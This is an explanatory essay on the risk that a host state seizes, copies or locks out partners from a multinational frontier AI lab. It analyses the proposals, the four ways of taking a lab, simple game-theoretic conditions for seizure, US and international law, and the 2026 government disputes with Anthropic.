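# Host-country seizure risk and the location of a joint AI lab's compute

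## What could a host country take from a joint AI lab?

A joint AI lab is a project in which several states together own or oversee the training of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. Its member states would pool money, researchers and compute, which means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centers that house them. Earlier joint projects include CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which many governments fund together, and Intelsat, founded in 1964, which gave the United States and its allies a shared satellite network.

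A joint lab's data centers have to stand on some state's soil, and only that state (the host) controls the roads, courts and power grid around them. If the models became valuable enough, the host could decide to keep them for itself. "Seizure" here means a host taking control of the lab's chips, models or staff against the agreed rules, whether by military force or by court order.

No joint frontier lab exists as of early December 2026, so no host country has seized anything from one. The evidence on what a host could take comes from proposals and from reasoning about what a data center contains.

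### The proposals

The most centralised design, and one of the earlier ones, is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do.) They proposed a single high-security facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid every other training run above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The facility would stand on neutral ground, and they gave Singapore as an example. They set aside the question of whether states would agree to this. A host that seized the facility would have the only advanced lab among the states that had kept the rules.

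"CERN for AI" covers several proposals. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes their common core as an international project that its members jointly operate and control, open either to Western allies or to the whole world. Bostrom, a philosopher, grants that such a project could be fairer than a national one but doubts that it could keep secrets. Its staff would come from many countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, and unlike CERN's staff, who study fundamental physics, they would work on code and models worth stealing.

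*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by an Oxford-led group (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies other than the United States and China that have researchers and data but too little compute to stay at the frontier alone. The case for pooling is that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, so ten countries that share one model pay for it once. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, and would build on European public supercomputers and on planned sites of 100,000 or more AI chips each.

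The philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is the proposal that deals most openly with seizure. His draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. The rest of the equity would go to later investors and to countries that refrain from training their own frontier models. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights or deploying the model would require two-thirds of the votes.

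That imbalance has a precedent in the original Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and that the interim rules guaranteed it would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. But an AGI would be more valuable to seize than a communications satellite. Half the compute in MacAskill's proposal would be on American soil, and he warns that the United States might take full control of the data centers once they had produced an AGI. He therefore proposes encrypting the weights and installing kill switches that would let members disable the chips from abroad. He describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

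Bostrom would prefer not to create a new interstate body. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments, perhaps with a 20% cap for any single country. The host country regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them. This is not strictly a joint lab, since shareholders rather than states would own it, but the foreign owners would face the same risk of seizure. Bostrom discusses this risk as expropriation, the legal term for a state's taking of foreign-owned property.

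Governments' own proposals have been more modest. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body would not train models, so a host country would have little to seize from its offices.

A more relevant plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab launched on 2 December 2026 by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first phase will bring in more than €1 billion, including €800 million pledged over five years by private partners such as the chipmaker AMD. The states plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year. Telecompaper's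 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint lab for frontier models, and it should open in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI is the nearest thing to a joint frontier lab that governments have announced, but it has not started work. Its ownership fits, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* explains that a consortium of the states would be the lab's shareholder. Its scale fits less well. The 100 million hours equal about 11,400 chips running nonstop for a year, less than half of the 24,000 in Jupiter, a single German supercomputer. The Élysée also presents EFAI as a home for research that goes beyond today's language models and is too long-term for venture capital.

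### Where the chips are

Anyone founding a joint lab today would find the world's AI compute very unevenly distributed. Using data that the research group Epoch AI had gathered by 25 October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They measure compute in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The total is 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China, and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined.

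These figures are more than a year old, and companies in this field build quickly. The word "controls", used to describe the United States' share, could refer to chips on American soil or to chips that American companies own elsewhere. The difference matters for seizure because a host can physically take chips on its own soil, but can reach chips abroad only by giving orders to the owner's headquarters. Either way, a lab that wanted to train a frontier model soon, on existing chips, would be pushed towards the United States. A lab that went elsewhere would still depend on the United States for hardware, since access to enough compute means, in practice, American-made chips.

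### What a host would find

The chips are the bulkiest asset a host could take. They are expensive, nobody can duplicate them at will, and if the host has them, the other members don't. Abecassis and colleagues project a cost of about $5.7 billion for a leading cluster in 2026 and about $1.1 billion for a leading training run, though they caution readers about the method. They also note that the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by then.

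The training run produces the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who can read that file and has enough chips can run the model. The file is very small relative to what it cost to produce. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A host could also take the lab's code and what the lab has learned about which training methods work. Frontier developers mostly keep this knowledge as trade secrets because a patent would publish it, and once a host has learned a secret, no court can reverse that. A joint lab might also hold its members' own data. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to contribute proprietary datasets, some of which those governments would presumably be very unwilling to let a neighbour have.

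The staff know how to run the lab, including details nobody has written down. The host's grid probably already supplies the lab's electricity. Taking over the power supply would let the host stop the lab without entering the building, though it would not give the host any secrets.

### Four ways of taking it

The most visible way for a host to take the hardware is to send police or soldiers to occupy the data center. But a host may not need to send anyone. Bostrom lists the powers that the United States already holds over its defence contractors, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the government force a company to accept its orders and put them ahead of other customers'. A lab whose chips must serve the host's projects first has lost much of the use of its hardware, even though it still owns it. Bostrom expects investors to worry about this sort of "de facto expropriation".

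The host could also copy the weights in secret, leaving the lab intact and the members still paying for it. It could then run its copy elsewhere, or train it further for purposes the members had ruled out. How much the copy is worth depends on what other chips the host has. The United States could run a stolen model on its own chips the same day. A small neutral host might have nowhere to run it except the joint lab, in which case it would have to take the hardware too and give up the secrecy.

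A host can also shut the other members out without moving anything. It might cancel foreign researchers' visas, close their accounts, or hold up a model's release on grounds of national security. Each step can look like ordinary regulation. In Bostrom's model, the host openly keeps the right to vet technical staff and to block a product it thinks unsafe. The other members would struggle to tell a real safety review from a pretext, at least for the first few months. The host could later reverse these steps and deny that they were a seizure.

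Lastly, the host can order the staff to work for the state. MacAskill would contract the development out to companies, and he names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates, so many of the engineers would work for firms subject to American law. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements on pain of imprisonment. A consortium can't imprison anyone itself, so a state would have to do it, most likely the host, and this would give the host legal power over the people who could resist it. Foreign staff might refuse and go home, if the host let them leave.

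A real seizure would probably combine these. For example, a government planning to occupy the data center would be wise to copy the weights first.

In the bridge-power blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues advise against renting compute abroad, because a foreign provider could get at the lab's data and algorithms, tamper with the model's behavior, or cut off access if rivalry intensified. They had outsiders in mind, but a host inside the partnership would have the same physical access to the machines. The four acts leave out tampering, and a host might quietly change the model and let the other members go on using it.

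### Owning, holding and using

"Taking" something can mean changing its legal title, its physical custody, or its usability. Legal title is a right to the thing that a court would recognise. Physical custody is having it within reach. Usability is the technical ability to make it work, which for a model requires a readable file, enough working chips, power, and people who can run it. The four acts change these in different combinations.

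| Act | Legal title | Physical custody | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the hardware | Stays with the lab, unless the host passes a law to take it | Passes to the host | Passes to the host if the chips still run and someone can operate them |
| Copying the weights | Stays with the lab | Host and lab each have a copy | The lab keeps it; the host gains it if it can read the file and has chips |
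| Shutting members out | Stays with the lab | Stays at the site | The other members lose it |
| Ordering the staff to work | Stays with the lab | Stays at the site | The host gains the skill to run and alter the models |

Legal title hardly changes in any of the rows, which is a reason to be wary of remedies that protect only title. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the new organisation owns every model it makes. A court might well uphold that, and the model would still be on American servers. Treaties and host agreements (which set out an international organisation's immunities on its host's soil) mainly protect title. Choosing a neutral site or spreading the data centers over several members changes who has custody. Encrypted weights and kill switches don't change custody but target usability, so the host has the building but can't run the model.

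EFAI shows how much the three can differ, even with no crisis in sight. The consortium would own the lab, but the lab would own few of the machines, because the states mean to contribute reserved time on public infrastructure. Each government would therefore have custody of its share from the first day, and could shut its partners out without seizing anything, by refusing them the time they had reserved. Secret copying may matter much less. EFAI's founders say they want open science, and if that extends to publishing the weights, a host would have no need to copy them secretly. The founders have not yet settled the licences or, as Libnanews points out, named the sites that will supply the computing time.

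## When would a host gain by seizing the lab?

A host that seized a joint lab would give up its share of a working partnership, and the other members would try to punish it. It would gain only if the lab were worth more to it than these losses. Economists have studied this choice for foreign-owned mines and factories, and political scientists have studied a similar choice in their work on the causes of war. No joint frontier lab exists yet to test their theories on, so applying them to AI means reasoning by analogy.

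### Sunk capital

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the mine is built, the money is sunk and the company can't move the mine to another country, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions, or seize it. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into hostages.

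The members of a joint lab would be in the company's position. The time to ask for protection would be while they were still choosing a site and could make the candidate hosts compete. A finished data center with its own power supply is about as hard to move as a mine, so the members would lose that leverage once it was built.

Vernon had raw materials in mind, and other scholars doubted that his argument held for manufacturing. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, cite evidence from the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to depend on the foreign carmakers and lobbied on their behalf. An AI lab looks more like a car plant than a mine. Chips and models, unlike copper, go out of date within a few years, so a host that took them would soon want the next generation.

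Thomas and Worrall modelled the problem mathematically. In each period a company decides how much to invest, and the host either honours the contract or confiscates all the output. No court can stop the host, but the company can refuse ever to invest again. If there were only one period, the host would confiscate, and the company would foresee this and not invest. If the relationship has no fixed end, the host honours the contract as long as the future payments it expects are worth more than the output it could confiscate today. The best contract they found starts with too little investment and pays the host late, so that the host always has more to look forward to. Investment can then grow, in some cases to the level it would have reached without the risk of seizure.

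Companies arrived at similar tactics on their own. Thomas and Worrall mention firms that spread a process over several countries, chose technology that was hard to run without outside help, or held back crucial investments. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," one executive explained. A joint lab could likewise start with a modest cluster and add chips each year that the host kept its word.

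All of this works only if the host expects to need its partners again. If a host came to believe that the next AI model could do the foreign researchers' work and design its own successors, it would be in the final period of Thomas and Worrall's model, in which the host always confiscates.

### Promises that expire

Even if a host sincerely promised to leave the lab alone, its partners would still have reason to worry. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when war is costly and some peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. No authority above states enforces their deals, so a state can't guarantee that it will keep its promises later. If its power is about to grow, it will soon gain by demanding more than it agreed to, and its rival may prefer to attack while it still has a good chance of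 winning, even if neither side misreads the other's motives.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of war fit one mechanism. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits. Either can use force to lock in a share, but fighting destroys part of the total. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what each side could secure by force at time t, B is the value of the whole stream, and δ is the weight both sides put on the next period. The left side of the inequality is the growth in side 1's strength from one period to the next. The right side is what both sides together would save by not fighting. When the growth exceeds the saving, side 1 cannot credibly offer enough to stop side 2 from acting now.

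In a joint lab, the host would be side 1. Before a training run ends, it has expensive chips on its soil, and afterwards it also has a finished model within reach. The other members could act early without starting a war, by refusing to join or by holding back chips and staff. The commitment problem would therefore hurt the host even if it never seized anything. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength, since its rival then has less reason to attack. A host might likewise accept locks on the model in order to have partners at all.

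A pledge would be easier, but in Fearon's model a statement that requires no sacrifice doesn't change the other side's behaviour, because an insincere state would make it too. Bostrom suggests that American leaders periodically reaffirm that they won't nationalise an AGI company, and he considers even informal pledges better than nothing. By Fearon's reasoning, such pledges would have very little value unless leaders who broke them suffered politically at home.

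Fearon's account also gives a joint lab less reason to rely on Thomas and Worrall's result. In their model, the host refrains from seizure because the company can punish it later. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time doesn't deter them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The post puts the chance above 50% that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could then no longer hold it to treaties it had signed earlier. The estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, but a host's leaders could have reason to seize the lab if they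 believed something similar.

The speed of AI progress also matters. Powell discusses a model, also by Fearon, of two states bargaining over land that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the states keep adjusting the terms and never fight. But if one strip of land, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance sharply, they may go to war over it. Similarly, if a joint lab's models improved gradually, its members would have time to renegotiate, but a sudden leap might leave them no time.

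Fearon doubts that his mechanism alone produced the war in 1914, though he thinks German leaders were readier to risk one because they feared Russia's growing army. A host whose power was about to jump would likewise be tempted to seize the lab, but it might still decide not to.

### A condition for seizure

A host gains by seizing the lab when

p × S − C > J

S is the value to the host of exclusive control, p is the chance that it can make the seized assets work, C is the cost of retaliation and lost supplies, and J is the value of the host's share if cooperation continues. The host's decision depends on its leaders' estimates of these quantities, even if those estimates are poor. The left side closely resembles Powell's payoff to fighting, which is the chance of winning multiplied by what survives the war.

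The numbers in the table are illustrative. J starts at 52 out of 100 to match the 52% stake that the United States would hold in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI".

| Case | S | p | C | J | p × S − C | Does seizure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 0.9 | 20 | 52 | 70 | Yes |
| Locks on the model | 100 | 0.4 | 20 | 52 | 20 | No |
| Locks, but exclusive control is worth more | 300 | 0.4 | 20 | 52 | 100 | Yes |
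| Locks, and the host's share grows in step | 300 | 0.4 | 20 | 156 | 100 | No |

Without protection, the host nets 70 by seizing the lab and 52 by cooperating, so it seizes. Locks that cut its chance of running the model to 0.4 reduce its net gain from seizing to 20, so it cooperates. If the value of exclusive control later rises to 300, the locks would have to cut that chance below 0.24 to still deter seizure.

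The last row shows that if the lab becomes three times as useful to everyone, the host's 52% share is worth 156 and the host doesn't gain by seizing the lab. Seizure becomes more tempting when the value of exclusive control grows faster than the value of a share. A country loses little by sharing a model for designing medicines with eight partners, but much of the value of a model that can break into any military network lies in nobody else having it. Sole control of such a model would probably also reduce C, because the other members would be less able to retaliate.

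The remedies act on different terms. Kill switches and locks on the weights lower p. Splitting the compute among members lowers S because each host can take only a part. It may also lower p if that part can't run the model alone. Treaties and threats to cut off supplies raise C. A bigger share for the host, or one that it receives later, raises J.

Moving to a neutral site changes the host and therefore every term. A small state might have few other chips to run a model on and a lot of trade to lose, but its stake would also be small. MacAskill's eight smaller founders would average just under 2% each. With J at 2, S at 100 and C at 20, such a host would gain by seizing the lab at any p above 0.22. The locks that restrained the United States in the second row would not restrain this host unless its p were much lower or its C much higher.

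A lock that halves p also halves the expected prize, pS, whatever the size of S. A penalty, C, is a fixed amount, so it has to be raised as S grows if it is to keep deterring the host. If S is 300 and there are no locks, p returns to 0.9 and C would have to reach 218 to deter the host.

### What a host would lose

Forethought's paper on the "Intelsat for AGI" lists threats that other countries could use to bring the United States into a joint project. Most of these threats could also deter a host from seizing the lab later. The one most specific to AI is refusing to supply chips, or the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto them. This is why MacAskill makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members. He leaves out Taiwan, where Nvidia's chipmaker TSMC is based, because he hopes this will make it easier for China to join. Taiwan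 could join later, but until then the founders would not directly control the supplier whose refusal would probably hurt the host soonest.

An embargo also takes time to have an effect. The chips already in the data center would keep running the day after a seizure. Withholding lithography machines would take even longer to matter, because they go to factories that make chips for later years. An embargo would be a serious threat to a host that needed several more rounds of training, but a host that already had the model it wanted might decide to endure it.

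A host still waiting for most of its American chips has an obvious reason not to seize the lab. For example, in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A year later, Washington had approved only a fraction of the chips promised to the Emirati company G42, according to Broadband Breakfast. These are commercial deals, though, and no Gulf government has tried to seize the sites, so the deterrent is untested.

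An article in War on the Rocks describes access to chips and cloud computing as a fragile source of American leverage over the Gulf. Its strength depends largely on whether China can offer an alternative. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argued in 2025 that Beijing had no significantly better offer to make, because China couldn't yet produce enough advanced chips for itself. But Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* suggests that the Gulf states could still reach their goals by a longer and more complicated route involving Beijing. If Chinese production grows, C will fall for every host that is willing to switch. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* offers developing countries a sensible framework for benefiting from AI without deepening their dependence on any one supplier. A host that followed it would have less to fear from its partners.

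The other members could also call their researchers home. MacAskill's list includes bans on citizens working for American AI projects, and a lab that lost half its engineers in a week would struggle for a while. This threat weakens as AI does more of the research. Members could also close their markets to the host's AI products, which would matter more to a host that wanted the lab for profit than to one that wanted it for military use.

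The most extreme threats on the list are cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and war. A speaker quoted by Broadband Breakfast said that Iran had already targeted data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. But members who bombed a seized lab would destroy their own investment and risk a war with the host, so the host might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

A penalty also deters a host only until the members impose it. Thomas and Worrall recount that when the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 over the nationalisation of American oil companies' facilities, the government had no aid left to lose and went on to take nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities. Members of a joint lab would do better to keep some penalty in reserve, such as withholding next year's chips.

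### A host that already has control

The United States might never need to seize a lab in which it had most of the votes and American companies did the work. It would already have much of what exclusive control could give it, so J in the condition would be worth more than 52% of the profits. This objection is a good one in ordinary times. But the partners wouldn't necessarily be safe just because no seizure had happened, since a host can get its way by outvoting them.

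But the two-thirds rule in MacAskill's draft treaty covers more than releasing and deploying models. It also applies to which company builds the AI, who may commercialise it, how the rules are enforced, and what limits to put on the AI's values, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country. The United States and all eight other founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just over two-thirds. So the United States could run the lab from day to day, but it could not lawfully turn the AI into a purely American one without other countries' support. A government would most want to do that in a crisis, and without that support it would have to break the agreement.

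The objection is much weaker for a host that supplies mainly land and electricity. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* cites a survey of 46 announced African AI projects, worth $12.7 billion, in which physical investment was expanding while a few global technology firms kept control of the computing. A host in that position has little influence to give up. Seizure would change far more for it than for the United States, if the host could get the machines to work.

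People within the host country would also have different stakes in a seizure. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more tempting targets than defence contractors, because they may earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters may blame them for lost jobs. He proposes letting influential people in the host country buy shares, so that those best placed to stop a seizure would lose money if it happened. A lab owned only by governments would lack this protection, but MacAskill's version could have some of it, since companies and individuals could buy some non-voting shares.

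### A host that copies in secret

A careful host might leave the lab alone and copy the weights. Fearon's gunslingers would each choose stealth over an open fight, and for the same reason: a host that nobody catches pays no penalty and keeps its share of the partnership. The condition for copying is therefore different. If K is the worth of a secret copy and q is the chance that the members find out, end the partnership and retaliate, copying pays when

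p × K > q × (J + C)

A secret copy should be worth less to the host than exclusive control, because the other members still have the model and the host has to hide how it uses its copy. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that K is 40, q is 0.3, p is 0.9 and J is 52, and that the members have doubled the penalty, C, from 20 to 40. Open seizure now yields 50, just under the 52 from cooperating, so the host no longer gains by it. The host still gains by copying, since 36 is more than 27.6. In this example, members who relied on threats alone would have moved the host from open seizure to secret copying.

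Locks do better here, because with p at 0.4 the copy's expected worth falls to 16 and the host doesn't make one. Better detection would also work, since with the higher penalty copying stops being worthwhile once q rises above about 0.39. But it would be hard to catch a host using its copy. The LessWrong post notes that satellites can show how much data center capacity a country has, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out which algorithms run there. The members would have their best chance of catching the theft during the copying, inside a lab where their own staff work.

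## What may a host lawfully do, and can a treaty stop it?

A host that takes the lab openly, rather than copying the weights in secret, may be acting legally under its own law, because every government has some power to take or direct property on its soil. A treaty can forbid the taking, but courts in many countries, including the United States, will apply a later statute over an earlier treaty. No court has yet ruled on the seizure of a joint AI lab, so the evidence comes from statutes, treaties, older cases, and two disputes in 2026 between the American government and Anthropic.

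### What American law allows

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", usually the market price. This power, called eminent domain, gives the members a fair chance of being paid but very little chance of keeping the lab. The government can take title to land and buildings on the day it files its claim and deposits an estimate of the price. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property too, so the government would probably owe the lab something for its weights and training methods. The Court ruled in 1931 that owners from friendly foreign countries have the same right to payment, though a foreign government suing for its own stake would have a less certain claim.

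A president can't use this power without Congress. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order. How that would apply to a data center is unclear.

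The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act mostly give the government a power to issue orders. Federal agencies routinely use it to have their purchases filled before those of a company's other customers. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes this routine use from a much broader power, under which the president can make a company accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The Trump and Biden administrations both used the allocation power to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it has seen little other use since the Korean War.

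A joint lab's chips are presumably "facilities", so a president could try to allocate most of them to military work. The Act also says that a company doesn't have to pay damages if it breaks other contracts to obey an order. If the members had hired an American company to build their models, they could not sue it for damages if it dropped their work because the government ordered it to.

The main powers of the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that President Trump invoked part of the Act for oil production on 22 October, which suggests that Congress extended it.

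Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets a president freeze property once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. It applies only to property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and a joint lab would have several such interests. A freeze would leave the members owning the lab but unable to use it. The Act allows confiscation only if the United States has been attacked or is engaged in armed hostilities, and only of property belonging to those the president holds responsible, so allies should be safe from it.

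A host could use export controls to shut out the members' staff. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to her home country. If the host required a licence for this and didn't grant one, it could force foreign researchers out of a joint lab without entering the building.

### Two disputes with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, under a contract that barred their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if it refused.

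Rozenshtein thinks the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded. If the department wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the Act's broad wording on allocation would support that argument. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell a Claude without limits as a product to anyone. An order to retrain the model would look much more like a demand for a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly cover. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech, but that question is unsettled in American law.

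A joint lab could easily face the same demand. Its members might agree to limit military use, which MacAskill's draft treaty would allow by a two-thirds vote, and an American president might then order the contractor to ignore the limits. Rozenshtein expects that a company in this position would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and would ask a court for an emergency order. He also points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

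Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called this political theater in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, and their forecast was half right. The department had issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August, six months after the designation, a judge in California found the first to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

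The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the second by "any person", which can include a well-meaning American company. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the department had skipped steps the statute required before a designation, but treated the error as harmless.

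Both rulings stand for now. The department can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while the rest of the government can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree.

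In this dispute, the government stopped buying from Anthropic but seized nothing. Still, the appeals court's reasoning should worry anyone planning a joint lab on American soil. The department objected that Anthropic builds restrictions into its models, and the members of a joint lab would want to do the same.

The second dispute lasted 18 days and came closer to a seizure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including those Anthropic employed in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and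 civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

The law firm Mayer Brown thought the legal basis was novel. The department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter also covered Canadians, although one of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

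The government eased the order on 26 June, letting some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew it on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and to work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In a joint lab, the same letter would have locked out the staff of every member except the United States on the day it arrived, even though its legal theory might well have failed in court a year later.

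### Germany and China

Germany would need a new law to seize an AI lab, but it could probably pass one quickly. Its constitution allows expropriation only for the public good and under a statute that provides compensation, which may be less than the market price. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, parliament took only weeks to amend the Energy Security Act so that the government could place energy companies under state trusteeship, for six months at a time, and expropriate them as a last resort. That Act doesn't cover AI. Owners can challenge a seizure in the German courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, which protects property but allows governments considerable discretion.

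The Chinese government has less need to seize anything because it already has other powers over AI labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists several, including cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, and control over who gets compute. China's investment law promises foreign investors compensation if the state expropriates them, but the country's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. The government could therefore obtain the weights from the lab's Chinese staff without expropriating the investment. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would hesitate to take over a leading lab outright because it might lose the researchers. This hesitation would protect a lab only while Beijing still needed its researchers.

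### Rules on expropriation

Under customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, a state may expropriate foreign property if it acts for a public purpose, doesn't discriminate, follows a fair procedure and pays compensation. States have argued for most of a century about how much they must pay. The United States has long insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, while a 1962 UN resolution called only for "appropriate" compensation. A host that paid full price for a joint lab and gave a plausible national security reason might not break any customary rule.

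Under customary law, a company's place of incorporation also affects which government can bring a claim on its behalf. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company, and that only Canada could bring a claim. If a joint lab were an ordinary company registered in the host country, its foreign shareholders' governments might therefore have no customary claim if the host took its assets. Founders could reduce this risk by registering the company elsewhere or, better, by creating the lab by treaty as an international organisation.

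Investment treaties get around this problem by letting foreign shareholders take the host to arbitration themselves. More than two thousand of these treaties are in force, but of the eight countries that would join the United States in founding MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", only South Korea has one that lets its investors take the US government to arbitration. If the United States invokes that treaty's exception for essential security interests, as it surely would after seizing a frontier AI lab, the arbitrators must accept that the exception applies.

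The European Future AI Initiative's founding states are all in the European Union, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* (2018) that investors from one member state can't use treaties between members to take another member to arbitration. Investors in the initiative would therefore have to rely on the host's courts and EU law. This is probably good enough for allies who trust each other's judges, though a crisis could weaken that trust.

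Treaty protection is also limited because regulation in the public interest usually doesn't count as expropriation, even when it costs the owner a lot. The members might persuade a tribunal that cancelled visas and an endless safety review amounted to disguised expropriation, but the burden of proof would be on them.

### Immunity for the premises

Expropriation law mostly sets the compensation a host must pay for taking the lab, but a host agreement can forbid the taking altogether. Such agreements usually make the premises "inviolable", which means the host's officials may not enter without the organisation's permission. CERN has had such an agreement with Switzerland since 1955. The UN's 1946 convention on its immunities goes further by protecting UN property from requisition and expropriation, even by an act of the host's parliament. The UN's agreement with the United States also covers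 electricity, a protection that a joint lab would badly want. If supplies run short, the American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies.

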